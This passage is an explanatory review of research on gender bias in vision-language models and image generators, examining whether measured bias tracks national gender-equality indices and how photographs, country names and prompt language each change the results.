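# Gender bias in vision-language models across regions and cultures, and whether it tracks national indices of gender equality

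## What it would mean for a model's bias to track national gender equality

Vision-language models are AI models trained on images and text together. People use them to search photo collections, caption pictures, answer questions about photographs and make images from written descriptions. Many show gender bias, meaning that they systematically represent or treat women and men differently. For instance, image generators tend to produce a man when given the prompt "a photo of a software developer", as Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) note in their survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*.

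In *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) audited CLIP, an influential OpenAI model, and found more bias for regions that score lower on an international index of gender equality. Their result suggests that a model's bias tracks gender equality, meaning that its gender bias for a country or region rises as measured gender equality there falls. This claim leaves open how to define bias, region and equality, so two studies can reach different conclusions about it only because the researchers defined these terms differently.

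The question matters in practice because people in many countries now use the same model. Almost 90 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Indian users made more than a billion pictures with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in the month after its launch, more than users in any other country, according to the Free Press Journal's *India tops ChatGPT Images usage*.

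Bias tests have tended to rely on English text and US data. Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VISOGENDER*, built a benchmark of 690 photographs of people at work with English captions and compared the results with US labour statistics. Wu and colleagues likewise cite the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as the real-world reference in studies of image generators. Research on text-only models covers more languages but still has large gaps. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers and found no bias test for five of the 35 most widely spoken languages, Hausa and Javanese among them. More than half of the papers relied at least partly on material adapted from existing tests, such as translations of American stereotypes. If a model's bias does track national gender equality, a test run in English on American photographs will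 tend to understate the bias for less equal places; otherwise, a country's index score is a poor guide to where a model needs checking.

### Three kinds of model

A contrastive model, such as CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. During training the model receives images with their captions, and the training procedure adjusts both encoders until an image and its own caption point in similar directions while mismatched pairs point apart. The finished model scores how well any image fits any text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

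cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Here x is the image vector and t is the text vector. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the word "mechanic" has the vector (4, 3), a photograph of a man has (3, 4) and a photograph of a woman has (0, 2). The man's photograph scores (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The woman's scores (4×0 + 3×2) / (5×2) = 6/10 = 0.60. This toy model associates "mechanic" more strongly with the man than with the woman, by 0.36.

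Gaps in real models are usually far smaller, so researchers average over many photographs and words and check whether the result could be due to chance. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) scored 220 face photographs against 150 statements about jobs and activities, then swapped the gender labels to estimate how large a gap would appear if gender made no difference. Small gaps can still matter in practice, because an image search returns only the pictures with the highest scores.

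Stable Diffusion, one of the most studied image generators, passes a text prompt through CLIP's text encoder and then turns random noise, step by step, into an image that fits the resulting vector. A simple way to measure gender bias in such generators is to request a few hundred images of engineers and count how many show women. Mandal and colleagues suspect that some of this bias comes from CLIP.

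Chat models that read images predict the next words from a picture and some text. Hall and colleagues tested two captioning models, which work on the same principle. They gave the models a photograph of, for example, a doctor and the start of a caption, then compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. These models were generally less biased than contrastive models such as CLIP, so a result for CLIP may not hold for a chat model. A single chat model's bias can also vary. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), three of six models reversed the direction of their bias between two sets of photographs, and worked examples showing only men pushed the models towards male bias.

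### From an unequal society to a biased model

The Global Gender Gap Index, updated in the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2026*, scores countries on economic participation, education, health and political power, with 1 meaning parity between women and men. The UN Development Programme's Gender Inequality Index covers reproductive health, empowerment and the labour market, but its scale is reversed, from 0 for full equality to 1 for maximum inequality (Our World in Data, *Gender Inequality Index*, 2025).

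Nobody trains a model on these scores. If its bias follows them, something has to carry the inequality from the country into the model. Mandal and colleagues suggest a route, and it has three links:

1. From society to the web: in a less equal country, the images and captions that people put online show women in fewer roles, or in more stereotyped ones.
2. From the web to the training data: developers collect those images and captions in bulk, imbalance included.
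3. From the training data to the model: training turns the imbalance into associations between gender and words.

There is good evidence that gender imbalances in training data carry over to the model. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a public training set of about 400 million image–caption pairs. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in images whose captions contain the word, excluding images that show both women and men. They then compared these shares with the gender bias of a CLIP model trained on the same data. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the test photographs, and a linear fit predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Because the study compared social categories rather than countries, it suggests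 that a national imbalance in the training data would likely reach the model, but it doesn't show whether the data contains such an imbalance.

CLIP learned mainly from the English-language internet, as Mandal and colleagues point out, so much of what it associates with women in Egypt or Indonesia may come from captions that outsiders wrote. A model could then show more bias for a less equal country solely because foreigners stereotype it. Mandal and colleagues trace one of their findings, an association between the hijab and the word "terrorist", to the English-language data, and gaps in Egyptian schooling or pay would not explain it.

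Different kinds of study test different parts of this chain. Changing the photographs, the country named or the language of the prompt shows whether the model's bias varies by place at all. The bias measure and the equality index define the two ends of the chain, and a correlation between them does not test the links in between. Studies of online images and text test the link from society to the web. Controlling for factors such as national wealth tests whether something other than the chain could produce the same correlation. Some studies replace the index with job statistics or local surveys, which directly measure what the model is tested on, such as women's share of a job.

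### Same order, same size or larger

The claim that a model's bias tracks national gender equality can mean three things. The weakest version is that ranking countries by gender inequality gives the same order as ranking them by the model's bias. A stronger version is that the model matches reality, so that if 30% of a country's engineers are women, about 30% of the engineers in the model's pictures of that country are too. The third is that the model shows a larger imbalance than the real one, which researchers call amplification.

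Three invented countries show how these come apart.

| Country | Index score (1 = parity) | Women among real engineers | Women among engineers in the model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arda | 0.85 | 40% | 20% |
| Belmar | 0.75 | 30% | 12% |
| Corvia | 0.65 | 20% | 5% |

The share of women the model shows falls in perfect order with the index score, but it is too low in all three countries. The shortfall is largest in Arda, the most equal country, at 20 percentage points, compared with 15 in Corvia. A reader would therefore prioritize Corvia for help based on the correlation alone, but Arda based on the amplification alone. A second model that showed 30% women in every country would be right on average and exactly right for Belmar, without tracking the index at all.

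Real studies show the same difference between order and size. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models with text prompts only, and asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. When asked directly, general-purpose models gave answers that correlated with the local survey at 0.81 on average. When models wrote scripts and stories about a person in the same role, the results shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

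The survey also shows that matching reality can make a model's bias track gender equality less closely. Respondents in the United States described hairdressing as strongly female, while respondents in India placed it near neutral. A model faithful to both countries would show a smaller gender imbalance among hairdressers in India than in the United States, although South Asia is one of the lowest-scoring regions on the Global Gender Gap Index.

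Whether a model's gender bias exceeds real disparities depends on the baseline. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 professions and reports that image generators amplify male stereotypes, but not female ones, relative to both US and global labour data. *BAFIS* (2026), with prompts in English and German, reports no increase in bias over German labour statistics. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) uses the training data as the baseline. Women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images and 10% of those it generated, so the model appeared to amplify bias strongly. However, captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, while the test prompts never mention it: 68% of the training images of female mechanics had a caption that gave the gender, against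 30% for male mechanics. When the researchers compared the prompts only with similar captions that did not mention gender, average amplification across 62 occupations fell from 12.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

### Four meanings of "region"

A woman living in Kenya might upload a photograph taken in India and ask a model, in English, to redraw the scene in Mexico. English is not specific to any of these countries. A study of "regional" bias could vary where the user lives, where the photograph was taken, which country the prompt names, or which language the prompt uses, and each tests something different.

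Photographs show how a model responds to local faces, clothes and surroundings, though their origin is often uncertain. Mandal and colleagues collected theirs by searching Google in local languages through local internet addresses, which captures what a search engine shows people in a region, but the photographs may have been taken elsewhere. Naming a country in a prompt brings out whatever the model associates with that name, including what foreigners have written about the country. Where the user lives matters most for determining who bears the harm, but it is hard to test directly because a model has no access to this information unless the service provides it or the user's words reveal it.

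Language is the worst fit for a national index, because Spanish is spoken in some twenty countries with different scores, and India has one score but many languages. Language is also the most common proxy for culture in recent research on language technology. *CultureMINE* (2026) found that it was the main proxy in 72.8% of the papers surveyed, compared with 22.2% for geography. An earlier survey of 90 papers, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), found the two almost equally common, with 37 papers using region, 35 using language and 17 using both.

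The language of the prompts can change the result. Kazemi and colleagues named the same nationalities in English and in local languages. The shift towards men was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant in English prompts for India, Kenya and Nigeria. Someone who tested only English prompts would have concluded that the models showed little of this shift for those countries.

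### Gender as two perceived categories

According to Wu and colleagues, most studies of image generators sort people into women and men, and only some add a non-binary or neutral category. The sorting is usually based on appearance. Hall and colleagues could not ask the people in their photographs how they identify, so they had annotators record "perceived gender presentation" from faces, hair and clothing. Girrbach and colleagues used an automatic classifier, which never confused women with men in a check against human labels but sometimes assigned gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden. Seshadri and colleagues dropped every image for which CLIP's confidence in the gender was below 90%.

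These methods leave out non-binary people, mislabel people whose appearance does not match the gender cues that annotators or classifiers rely on, and discard ambiguous images that might have contradicted a clear result. Hair and dress also signal gender differently from place to place, and if a classifier makes more mistakes on photographs from some regions, part of the measured regional difference in bias will come from labelling errors. The national indices also use only two categories, comparing women with men.

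## Testing regions with local photographs and country names

To test whether a model is more biased for Egypt than for Germany, a researcher can pair photographs from each country with the same text, such as "a photo of an engineer", or name the country in the text. Either method can be used with contrastive models and chat models. Image generators usually start from text alone, so regional tests of them tend to rely on country names.

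Testing with local photographs and testing with country names can produce different results for the same model. For example, a model could treat photographs of Egyptian and German women alike but still associate the word "Egypt" with strong stereotypes.

### What else varies in local photographs

Photographs from two countries differ in clothing, pose, lighting, background and the kind of website they come from, as well as in the people they show. One country's pictures may be mostly posed stock photographs of bright offices, while another's may be mostly news photographs of streets. A contrastive model turns the whole image into a single vector, so all these differences affect the score.

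Comparing women with men inside each country removes the effect of differences in the photographs that change both sexes' scores equally, but not of those that change them unequally. Suppose that in country A men's photographs score 0.25 against "engineer" and women's score 0.22, a gap of 0.03. In country B the photographs are darker, which lowers every score by 0.02, to 0.23 and 0.20, so the gap is still 0.03. Now suppose that most of B's photographs of women come from wedding websites while the men's come from offices, and that the wedding setting lowers the women's score to 0.17. The gap doubles to 0.06, although the model may respond to women's faces in the same way in both countries.

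The wedding photos are a flaw in the test if the researcher wants to know how the model responds to women from B. But if the researcher wants to know what happens when people in B search an ordinary photo collection, the wedding photos belong in the test because the collection contains them.

Women whose pictures are online may also not be representative of women in their country. Hoda Heidari, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the news outlet Rest of World, for its 2023 article *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, that women in some cultures may be less willing to put pictures of themselves on the internet. A test set from such a country would then over-represent actresses, politicians and models. Heidari also warned that annotators who have to guess where people come from may more readily label a blonde white woman "American", or a Black man in traditional dress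 "Nigerian". A test built on those labels would itself contain these stereotypes.

### Country names and the outsider's view

Using country names lets a researcher keep the rest of the prompt the same and requires no photographs, but the names also bring in outsiders' views of a place. LAION-5B, the public collection behind Stable Diffusion, has 2.3 billion image–caption pairs in English and about as many in more than 100 other languages combined, according to Rest of World. *ViSAGe* (2024), a study of visual stereotypes around the world, cites work by Qadri and colleagues (2023) that found an "outsiders gaze" in generated images of South Asia.

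*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) reports one of the first large country-name tests to include gender. Ghosh and Caliskan gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Peru", covering 27 countries and six continents, and repeated each with "man", "woman" and "person of nonbinary gender" in place of "person". They generated 50 images for each of the 136 prompts, 6,800 in total.

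They used CLIP to measure how similar the "person" images were to the "man" images and to the "woman" images, averaging over all 2,500 pairs. They did not count how many "person" images showed men. With no country in the prompt, "person" was closer to "man" (0.64) than to "woman" (0.59), and furthest from "person of nonbinary gender" (0.41). "Person" was also closer to "man" than to "woman" for 23 of the 27 countries.

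Ghosh and Caliskan also noticed that the generator's safety filter blacked out some images of women, particularly from Latin America. They used a detector to estimate how likely the images were to be sexually explicit. The table shows both measures for the countries whose detector scores they listed. A positive lean means that "person" looked more like "man".

| Country in the prompt | Similarity of "person" to "man" | Similarity of "person" to "woman" | Lean towards men | Sexualization score for "woman" |
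|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.05 | 0.26 |
| UK | 0.67 | 0.51 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| USA | 0.66 | 0.57 | +0.09 | 0.32 |
| Japan | 0.71 | 0.62 | +0.09 | 0.13 |
| Venezuela | 0.70 | 0.61 | +0.09 | 0.77 |
| Peru | 0.71 | 0.62 | +0.09 | 0.63 |
| Australia | 0.75 | 0.68 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Colombia | 0.63 | 0.57 | +0.06 | 0.73 |
| India | 0.57 | 0.51 | +0.06 | 0.39 |
| Ethiopia | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
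| Mexico | 0.44 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| Egypt | 0.44 | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.28 |

The two measures show little relation to each other. Japan, the USA and Venezuela had the same lean towards men, but their sexualization scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.77. Neither measure clearly follows the Global Gender Gap Index. Of the 27 countries, Germany had the strongest lean towards men (0.17), with the UK and South Africa just behind. Egypt, which ranks far below all three on the index, had the strongest lean towards women. The model also sexualized Mexican women far more than Japanese women, although Japan ranks well below Mexico.

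The paper's headline finding, that the model sexualizes women of colour, is also too broad. Ghosh and Caliskan counted a prompt's images as unsafe when the detector's "sexy" score exceeded its "neutral" score. In their published list, only Colombia, Venezuela, Peru and Mexico met that criterion. India did not, Egypt scored lower than the USA, and Ethiopia slightly lower than the UK. The Latin American result is strong, though, and probably an underestimate, because the filter had already blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. Ghosh and Caliskan connect the result to a long history of Western media fetishizing Latin American women. If they are right, Colombia's score on an equality index would poorly predict how much the model sexualizes Colombian women.

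The similarity scores also have a weakness. For Papua New Guinea, "person" scored 0.31 against each of "man", "woman" and "person of nonbinary gender". When the researchers compared images by eye, a score that low meant "somewhat dissimilar". Gender can hardly explain why images of a person would differ from those of both men and women from the same country, so the score must reflect something else, such as background or clothing. Small differences between countries on this measure therefore deserve little weight.

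### Why "an American person" was a woman

Journalists at Rest of World gave Midjourney, a commercial image generator, the prompts "a person" and "a woman", along with prompts for houses, streets and food, each adapted to China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. They generated 100 images for each combination of prompt and country. The "person" prompts produced mostly men for every country except the United States. "An Indian person" produced 99 apparent men, almost all of whom looked over 60. "An American person" produced 94 women, five men and one masked figure.

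Chance doesn't explain a gap that large. If the true share of women were half, a sample of 100 images would usually land within about 10 percentage points of it. But the American result is hard to reconcile with the other 2023 test, where Stable Diffusion's "person from the USA" was closer to a man. The results for Mexico also conflict, since Midjourney drew mostly men, while Stable Diffusion's "person" leaned slightly towards women. The model, the wording and the measure all differed, and any of them could account for the disagreement. Both tests used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers should not be used to describe current generators.

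Midjourney's pattern only partly matches the Global Gender Gap Index. The United States ranks above India, Nigeria, Indonesia and China, but Mexico ranked above the United States in 2023 and Midjourney's images for it were still mostly male. With only six countries, five of them with the same skew, any correlation would depend almost entirely on the United States, which differs from the others in many ways, including being Midjourney's home country.

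It is also unclear what the index would explain. About half the people in each of these countries are women, so faithful pictures of "a person" would show women about half the time everywhere, regardless of pay or schooling. The American result looks like the opposite of bias against women when measured as the share of men, but it is nearly as lopsided as the Indian one when measured as distance from an even split, at 44 percentage points against 49.

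A country's gender equality could affect a model's bias only indirectly, through who gets photographed and captioned. Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, suggested to Rest of World that American media contain many women who are actresses, models and bloggers, most of them white. Heidari's point about women keeping pictures off the internet would work in the same direction. Both explanations are plausible, but neither concerns gender equality as an index measures it, since a country's websites can show many actresses even if the country elects few women.

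Developers' choices can also change the share of women in a model's output, even when conditions in the countries themselves stay the same. OpenAI found that filtering sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, an earlier generator, removed more pictures of women than of men, so the model produced more men. It then reweighted the remaining data to restore the balance, which raised the share of women again.

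### When the country name takes over the picture

A country name can affect an image so strongly that little else in the prompt matters. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, hiking, buying groceries or playing tennis, with 25 images per prompt. They compared each set with images of a person from the same country generated without naming an activity. High similarity means that adding the activity changed the picture very little.

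The average similarity was 0.40 for the USA, the UK and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries, all in Africa, Asia, Latin America or Oceania. Colombia had the lowest score of the 13, at 0.63, which was still well above the 0.42 for the UK and Australia. The images showed Britons cooking in aprons and playing golf in polo shirts, while Egyptians wore the striped headcloth of the pharaohs for both cooking and flying. People from Papua New Guinea, which scored 0.88, were shirtless and wore face paint in almost every activity.

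This is a serious problem for a test of gender and jobs. If "engineer" and "nurse" change the picture of a Papua New Guinean as little as "cooking" does, the share of women will be about the same for both jobs. The model will appear to have few occupational stereotypes for Papua New Guinea because the occupation hardly changed its pictures. A comparison with an equality index would then seem to show less bias in a less equal country.

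Many newer commercial systems rewrite the user's prompt before making the image, which adds another complication. Baumann (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 with 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Compared with English prompts that gave no cultural context, the rewriting added the fewest cultural markers for the United States and far more for non-Western and non-English-speaking contexts, drawing on a narrow and stereotyped vocabulary. Baumann also gave the original and rewritten prompts to generators that have no rewriting step, and the comparison showed that the rewriting itself produced stereotyping.

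Baumann studies cultural stereotypes rather than gender, but the finding undermines the main advantage of country-name tests, which is that only the name changes between prompts. Even when a researcher changes only the name, the generator may receive a short, plain prompt for the United States and a longer one for Kenya, with clothes and scenery that nobody asked for. A difference in gender bias between the two could come from those additions rather than from the image generator itself.

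### When one country absorbs every answer

Contrastive models can fail in a similar way. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, showed four models photographs of faces from six racial and ethnic groups. For each face, the model scored a list of texts of the form "A [trait] person from [country]", and the researchers recorded the country with the highest score. A country's result is the share of faces for which it came first:

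R(C) = (number of faces for which country C scores highest) / (number of faces)

For South Asian faces, the models had eight countries to choose from, so picking at random would give each about 12.5%. BLIP-2 chose Bhutan, which has fewer than a million people, most often for 11 of the 12 traits. Bhutan came first for 83% of faces when the trait was "honest", 86% when it was "criminal" and 99% when it was "lazy". Changing the trait from "honest" to "criminal" made almost no difference, so the 86% figure is not evidence that BLIP-2 stereotypes Bhutanese people as criminals.

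Madasu and colleagues reported these results by racial group rather than gender, but the same collapse would invalidate a gender comparison. An invented example shows how. Each number is the average score for the text "a hardworking person from [country]".

| Country in the text | Men's photographs | Women's photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| India | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

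If the individual photographs behave like the averages, Bhutan comes first for every man and every woman. Its result is 100% for both genders and India's is 0% for both, so neither country seems to have any gender bias. But the gender gap in the underlying scores is four times as large for India as for Bhutan. Recording only the winner discards the size of the gap, which is needed for a comparison with an equality index.

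Researchers can correct for the effect of a country's name by subtracting women's scores from men's within each country before comparing countries. If the word "Bhutan" raises every score by the same amount, the subtraction removes the increase. It does not remove an effect that differs between men's and women's photographs, so researchers should still check that changing the trait changes the scores.

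### A procedure for isolating the region

1. **Change only the region.** Use the same model version, settings, wording and number of images for every country. For generators, reuse the same random starting points as well. Ghosh and Caliskan deliberately left these random to imitate ordinary use, which suits a description of what users see but adds noise to a comparison between countries. For photographs, match the settings, so that women in offices face men in offices.

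2. **Record the prompt that the generator actually receives.** Turn rewriting off where the service allows it. Where it doesn't, save the rewritten text if the service reveals it, and treat the result as a measurement of the whole product rather than of the image model.

3. **Take several samples of each country from different sources.** For photographs, these might be news sites, personal albums and stock agencies. For names, vary the phrase: some of Midjourney's images for "an Indian person" had Native American headdresses, an ambiguity that "a person from India" largely avoids. Report each source separately. If two sources for Mexico differ from each other as much as Mexico differs from Japan, the test cannot rank the two countries.

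4. **Add a control with no country, and name the United States too.** The control shows how much a country name changes the result, but it is not a neutral starting point. In Ghosh and Caliskan's test, the images for plain "person" were closest to those for "person from the USA" (0.77) and furthest from those for Papua New Guinea (0.31). Nor is it simply an American control under another name, since all 100 of Midjourney's images of "an American person" included a flag.

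## Testing regions with the language of the prompt

A researcher can write the prompt in Arabic instead of naming Egypt in it or collecting photographs from Cairo. Researchers often use language as a stand-in for culture, partly because translation is cheap and partly because most people would not naturally write to a model in English. Only about 20% of the world's population speaks English fluently, as Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) note in *SoS*, a study of image generators. A model trained on Arabic captions might also have learned associations common among Arabic speakers.

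However, Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in countries with very different index scores. A test in English produces one bias score, which the researcher has to match with New Zealand's high index score, Pakistan's much lower one, or an average of English-speaking countries. Weighting that average by population gives India a large weight, while weighting it by the amount of text online favours the United States. The researcher could therefore change where English falls in the comparison without rerunning the model.

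### One accountant, several prompts

Translation can also change what a prompt says about gender. The English word "accountant" covers both women and men. German has *Buchhalter* for a man and *Buchhalterin* for a woman, and uses the masculine form when the person's gender is unknown, a convention called the generic masculine. A translator can avoid the choice by describing the job, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", though the German noun *Person* is itself grammatically feminine, whoever it refers to.

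Suppose an image generator produces these shares of women (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | English | German | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title ("accountant", *Buchhalter*) | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Description of the job | 35% | 25% | 10 points |

The difference between English and German is 20 points when the prompts use job titles but 10 points when both use a description, so the masculine noun probably accounts for much of the original difference. The remaining 10 points might reflect something about German-speaking societies, or they might arise because the model understands German less well.

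### Nine languages and 1.8 million portraits

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) introduces the MAGBIG benchmark for this kind of comparison. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious", in nine languages. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have masculine and feminine nouns for people. English and Japanese mark gender only in pronouns, and Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender.

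Each occupation has a direct prompt that gives the job title and an indirect prompt that describes the work. The direct prompt uses the generic masculine where the language has one. The five languages with gendered nouns also have explicitly feminine prompts. German has a fourth version with the "gender star", which joins the masculine and feminine forms into one word, as in *Jurist\*in* for a lawyer of any gender. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, and a native speaker of each language checked them and corrected about 10%.

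They ran all 3,630 prompts through five multilingual generators (MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina2) and collected 100 images with a visible face for each prompt. An automatic classifier labelled each face as a woman's or a man's. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of the 250 generated images checked.

The bias score is the mean absolute deviation from an even split:

MAD = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − 0.5|

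Here n is the number of prompts and pᵢ is the share of women in the images for prompt i. If women make up 5% of the accountant images and 95% of the nurse images, each share differs from 0.5 by 0.45, so the score is 0.45. A score of 0.5 means that every prompt produced images of only one gender. A generator that chose gender by coin flip would score about 0.04 with 100 images per prompt, because the flips rarely split evenly. Friedrich and colleagues used a higher random baseline, which works out to about 0.08.

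All five models scored well above that baseline on occupations in every language they supported. Adjectives produced less bias than occupations. For "accountant", sample images from MultiFusion and AltDiffusion showed mostly white men in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, so a male-dominated result does not require a masculine noun. But a masculine noun can change individual pictures. With the same random starting point, MultiFusion produced nearly identical portraits for English "doctor" and German *Doktor*, except for the person's apparent gender.

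The differences in bias between languages did not match their differences in grammatical gender. MultiFusion was substantially more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. Models were also biased in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender. Alexander Fraser, one of the researchers, nevertheless says in *Strength of gender biases in AI images varies across languages* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) that language structures have a considerable influence on bias. The experiment supports the narrower claim that changing the language or wording changes the result, but it gives no basis for predicting a model's overall bias from whether a language has gendered nouns.

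Indirect descriptions lowered the bias score on average but left it far above the random baseline. The improvement varied by model and language, and was not statistically significant for MultiFusion in English or Spanish or for AltDiffusion in Chinese. In German, the gender star did slightly better than the descriptions. However, it changed some images from men to women and rarely the reverse, probably because the text encoder splits *Jurist\*in* into pieces that include the feminine ending *-in*. Explicitly feminine prompts produced almost only women, so the models could depict women in these jobs.

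Neutral wording had modest drawbacks. The models needed 5% to 12% more attempts to produce 100 visible faces. The images also matched the original job-title prompts slightly less well, because a description of someone's work tends to produce a scene with a busy background instead of a portrait. That may not matter to a user who wants a picture of a pilot at work.

### When a guard is grammatically feminine

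The lack of a clear pattern in MAGBIG seems to conflict with Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), who report in *Beyond Content* that grammatical gender strongly affects generated images. In each of French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish, they chose 40 words whose grammatical gender goes against the stereotype. For example, French *une sentinelle* (a guard) is feminine even when the guard is a man, and German *der Wildfang* (a tomboy) is masculine. They used English and Chinese translations as controls and generated 28,800 images with three commercial models.

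The table averages their results over the five gendered languages.

| Model | Men shown for masculine words: English translation → original | Women shown for feminine words: English translation → original |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 14% → 82% | 22% → 36% |
| Ideogram v3 | 14% → 68% | 32% → 42% |
| DALL-E 3 | 40% → 71% | 49% → 35% |

Across the models, masculine words raised the share of men by 51 percentage points compared with English, and the increase was significant in all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine words raised the share of women by only 3 points, and the difference was significant in 7 of the 15 combinations. In DALL-E 3, the share of women fell with feminine words, by 28 points in German and 25 in Russian. Saeed and colleagues suspect that developers have already reduced bias in English, which would make the effect of feminine words harder to see. When compared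 with the Chinese translations instead of English, feminine words raised the share of women by 18 points.

Unfamiliar vocabulary could also explain this result, since some of these words are unusual and a model that doesn't recognize one may draw a man by default. That would greatly increase the share of men for the masculine words, which mostly describe stereotypically female concepts and produced few men when prompted in English. It would not increase the share of women for the feminine words, which describe stereotypically male concepts. Grammar probably still has some effect, because the original-language prompts produced men 74% of the time for masculine words and 62% for feminine ones, the opposite of what the stereotypes predict. But the 51-point figure likely overstates the effect of grammar alone. It also can't be applied to ordinary job titles, because the words were chosen to create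 a conflict between grammatical gender and stereotype.

Even a strong effect of grammar could leave MAGBIG's score unchanged. For example, English prompts might produce images in which 20% of engineers and 90% of nurses are women. The deviations from 50% are 0.30 and 0.40, which average to a score of 0.35. If masculine nouns lower both shares by 15 points, to 5% and 75%, the deviations become 0.45 and 0.25, and the score is still 0.35. The increased imbalance among engineers cancels the reduced imbalance among nurses. A study of grammar therefore needs to report the share of women in each job as well as the overall score.

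### Stereotypes that travel through English

A prompt in Turkish may not bring out associations from Turkish society. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver tested multilingual versions of CLIP in English, Farsi, Finnish, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Slovenian, Spanish, Turkish and Xhosa. The published paper covers four models (M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP, CAPIVARA-CLIP and SigLIP-2). An earlier version didn't include SigLIP-2.

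The models scored the same face photographs against translated texts in each language, so regional differences between photographs could not affect the comparison. FairFace supplied about 11,000 portraits, balanced by gender and race, and the rest came from PATA, which has 4,934 images. The texts concerned crime, agency (such as "a powerful person" versus "a powerless person") and communion (warmth and trustworthiness). The researchers translated the texts with OpenAI's o3 model and checked only some of the translations, so some differences between languages may come from translation errors.

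The "skew" score for gender is the difference between men's and women's average association scores, divided by the smaller average. Averages of 0.24 for men and 0.20 for women give a skew of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. Averages of 0.02 and 0.01 give a skew of 1, although the difference is a quarter as large. The measure can therefore exaggerate bias when a model barely associates either gender with the text.

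Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that every multilingual model had more gender bias than its English-only baseline. They also conclude that NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP-2, which use a single text encoder shared across languages, carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. This mostly did not happen in models with more loosely connected encoders. SigLIP-2, which had been debiased, showed less skew on agency and communion, but it kept English associations with crime and strengthened them in Xhosa.

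The detailed figures in the three-model version only partly support these conclusions. On FairFace in English, M-CLIP had a gender skew for crime of 0.87, compared with 0.23 for the corresponding English model, and CAPIVARA-CLIP had a skew of 1.00, compared with 0.45 for its English counterpart. For NLLB-CLIP, the text gives 2.58, but the tables give 0.07, well below the 1.19 of the English CLIP model with the same image encoder. One table lists 2.58 as the skew for race.

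The evidence for transfer has a similar problem. The text gives NLLB-CLIP an average gender skew for crime of 3.11 in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, but the FairFace table gives 0.11, 0.59 and 0.26, which average 0.32. That is lower than the 0.44 for CAPIVARA-CLIP, one of the models said to have avoided the transfer. The four-model version repeats both conclusions, but they deserve little confidence without corrected figures.

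Bias could still plausibly transfer from English because of how developers trained these models. NLLB-CLIP learned to connect text with images from about 106,000 English captions that its developer had machine-translated into 201 languages. M-CLIP's text encoder learned to give a translated caption the same vector that CLIP gives the English original. Both models therefore learned to connect Turkish text with images largely through English captions, although their text encoders had already seen Turkish text. A correlation between bias in Turkish and Turkey's index score would need some explanation other than the model learning Turkish society's biases from Turkish websites.

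*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* compares 4,900 matched prompts in English and Swahili on two text-based chat models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports that bias changes form between the languages. Researchers therefore cannot assume that bias found in English carries over unchanged to other languages.

### When the language outweighs the request

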